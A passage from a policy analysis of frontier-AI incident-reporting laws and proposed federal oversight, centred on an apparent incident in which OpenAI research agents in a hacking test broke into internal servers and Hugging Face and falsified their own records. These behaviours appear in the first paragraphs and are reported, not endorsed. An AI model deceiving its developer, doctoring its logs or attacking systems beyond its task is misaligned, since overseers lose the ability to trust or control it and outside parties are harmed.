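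The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records. But the laws exclude behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it, and OpenAI could argue that it designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking. The state could answer that OpenAI designed the test to see whether agents could break into practice targets, not to make them deceive OpenAI or attack Hugging Face. The state's reading seems better, though the state would still have to prove the increase in catastrophic risk.

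An earlier report would have been more useful. A 72-hour deadline counted from July 5, when OpenAI discovered the intruder on its internal server, would have expired on July 8, three days before the attack began, and California's 15-day deadline would have expired on July 20. But the final laws probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report what it knew on July 5, because it had little evidence of deception yet. The original RAISE text fits the loss of the server much better, because it covered a critical failure of technical controls if the failure provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

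A report on July 8 might not have prevented the attack. New York officials would have had three days to understand it, and the law gave them no power to halt a test. But they could have asked why agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which might have prompted someone at the company to look again.

The EU's AI Act would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market and ran about 5% of the agents, but probably not to the main attacker, an unreleased research prototype. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also requires a developer to reassess its framework after a near miss that suggests its risks aren't acceptable. The events of June 27 and July 5 could have counted as near misses, and a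 prompt reassessment might have revealed that nobody was monitoring the tests.

The public would have learned less from the state reports than it did from OpenAI. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and promise only anonymized yearly summaries. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with officials, but it prevents outsiders from knowing whether officials responded well.

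### Proposals for stronger triggers

Amodei proposed a much stronger federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but the law would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

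The waiting period would regulate internal use, which the state laws only require companies to report on. At one major model every 110 days, the wait would take up 55% to 82% of the usual gap between models. It would also give evaluators time to finish before a company depended on the model. But someone would have to decide when a model is "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by making several small improvements. A limit on total improvement over a year would be harder to avoid.

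The power to block training would fill the most obvious gap in the American laws. But a regulator without its own testers could easily misuse that power or fail to use it, because it would depend on the developer's account of the danger, as the FAA depended on Boeing's account of MCAS.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would license independent verification organizations to assess whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. This is a harder test than Illinois's audit, which a developer can pass by following a weak framework. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill, arguing that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies disclosed them.

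Freedman and Hadfield expect licensing to create a market that draws engineers and auditors away from AI developers and gives insurers evidence they can trust. They think organizations such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the expertise. The market could also reward lenient verifiers if developers chose their own. The government would have to test some models itself to know whether a verifier was doing good work.

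That last problem is one reason Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, prefers a single industry body under government supervision. His model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Every brokerage has to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and can overrule it. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need SEC approval first, which often takes a few months.

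Thomas proposes that Congress require every frontier developer to join a similar body, built out of the Frontier Model Forum. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and company fees would pay staff market wages. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, it would have to pass further tests before release. The body could suspend a model whose developer skipped those tests, and the supervising agency could sue if the body failed to act.

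This would deal with the race between developers better than separate frameworks do, since no company could gain by choosing weaker rules. It would also have the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. But an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, and three or four of them would know far more than anyone else involved. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power, and he wants strong independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He notes that a small group is easier to watch than the thousands of brokers among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid.

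### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that a leading company will help write rules that its rivals can't afford to meet. Anthropic also expects to spend heavily to train evaluators who might one day judge its competitors.

Thomas argues that the cost of complying with safety rules would hardly keep anyone out of the market, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing. This is convincing for testing and paperwork but less so for a waiting period, since the leading company may find it easier to keep its lead if every company has to wait. However, the wait would apply first to the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic.

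The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to keep developers from setting the thresholds or choosing who tests them. But it doesn't favor the present laws, because they already let each developer write the rules it has to follow, which is about as much influence as a company could gain by capturing its regulator.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them with safety duties. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification, as Gallagher reports. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July and said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests", according to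 the Daily Herald. Sacks also sees capture, but in the demand for rules rather than their absence.

New York had opened registration for large developers by November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Other state bills were less advanced. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373* (2026), which proposes third-party verification, was in committee in July. California's SB 813, which would license verifiers and give some legal protection to companies that used them voluntarily, was pending in April, according to Thomas. The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal in August.

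A single federal law would spare developers from filing similar reports in several states, and it would cover companies nationwide. The three states have prepared for one by allowing developers to meet some or all of their state duties through equivalent federal rules. California and New York would accept a federal standard for reporting incidents if it was at least roughly as strict as their own. Illinois would also require the federal rules to include independent audits. Congress could ignore these conditions and override the state laws, and American developers would then again follow their frameworks voluntarily.
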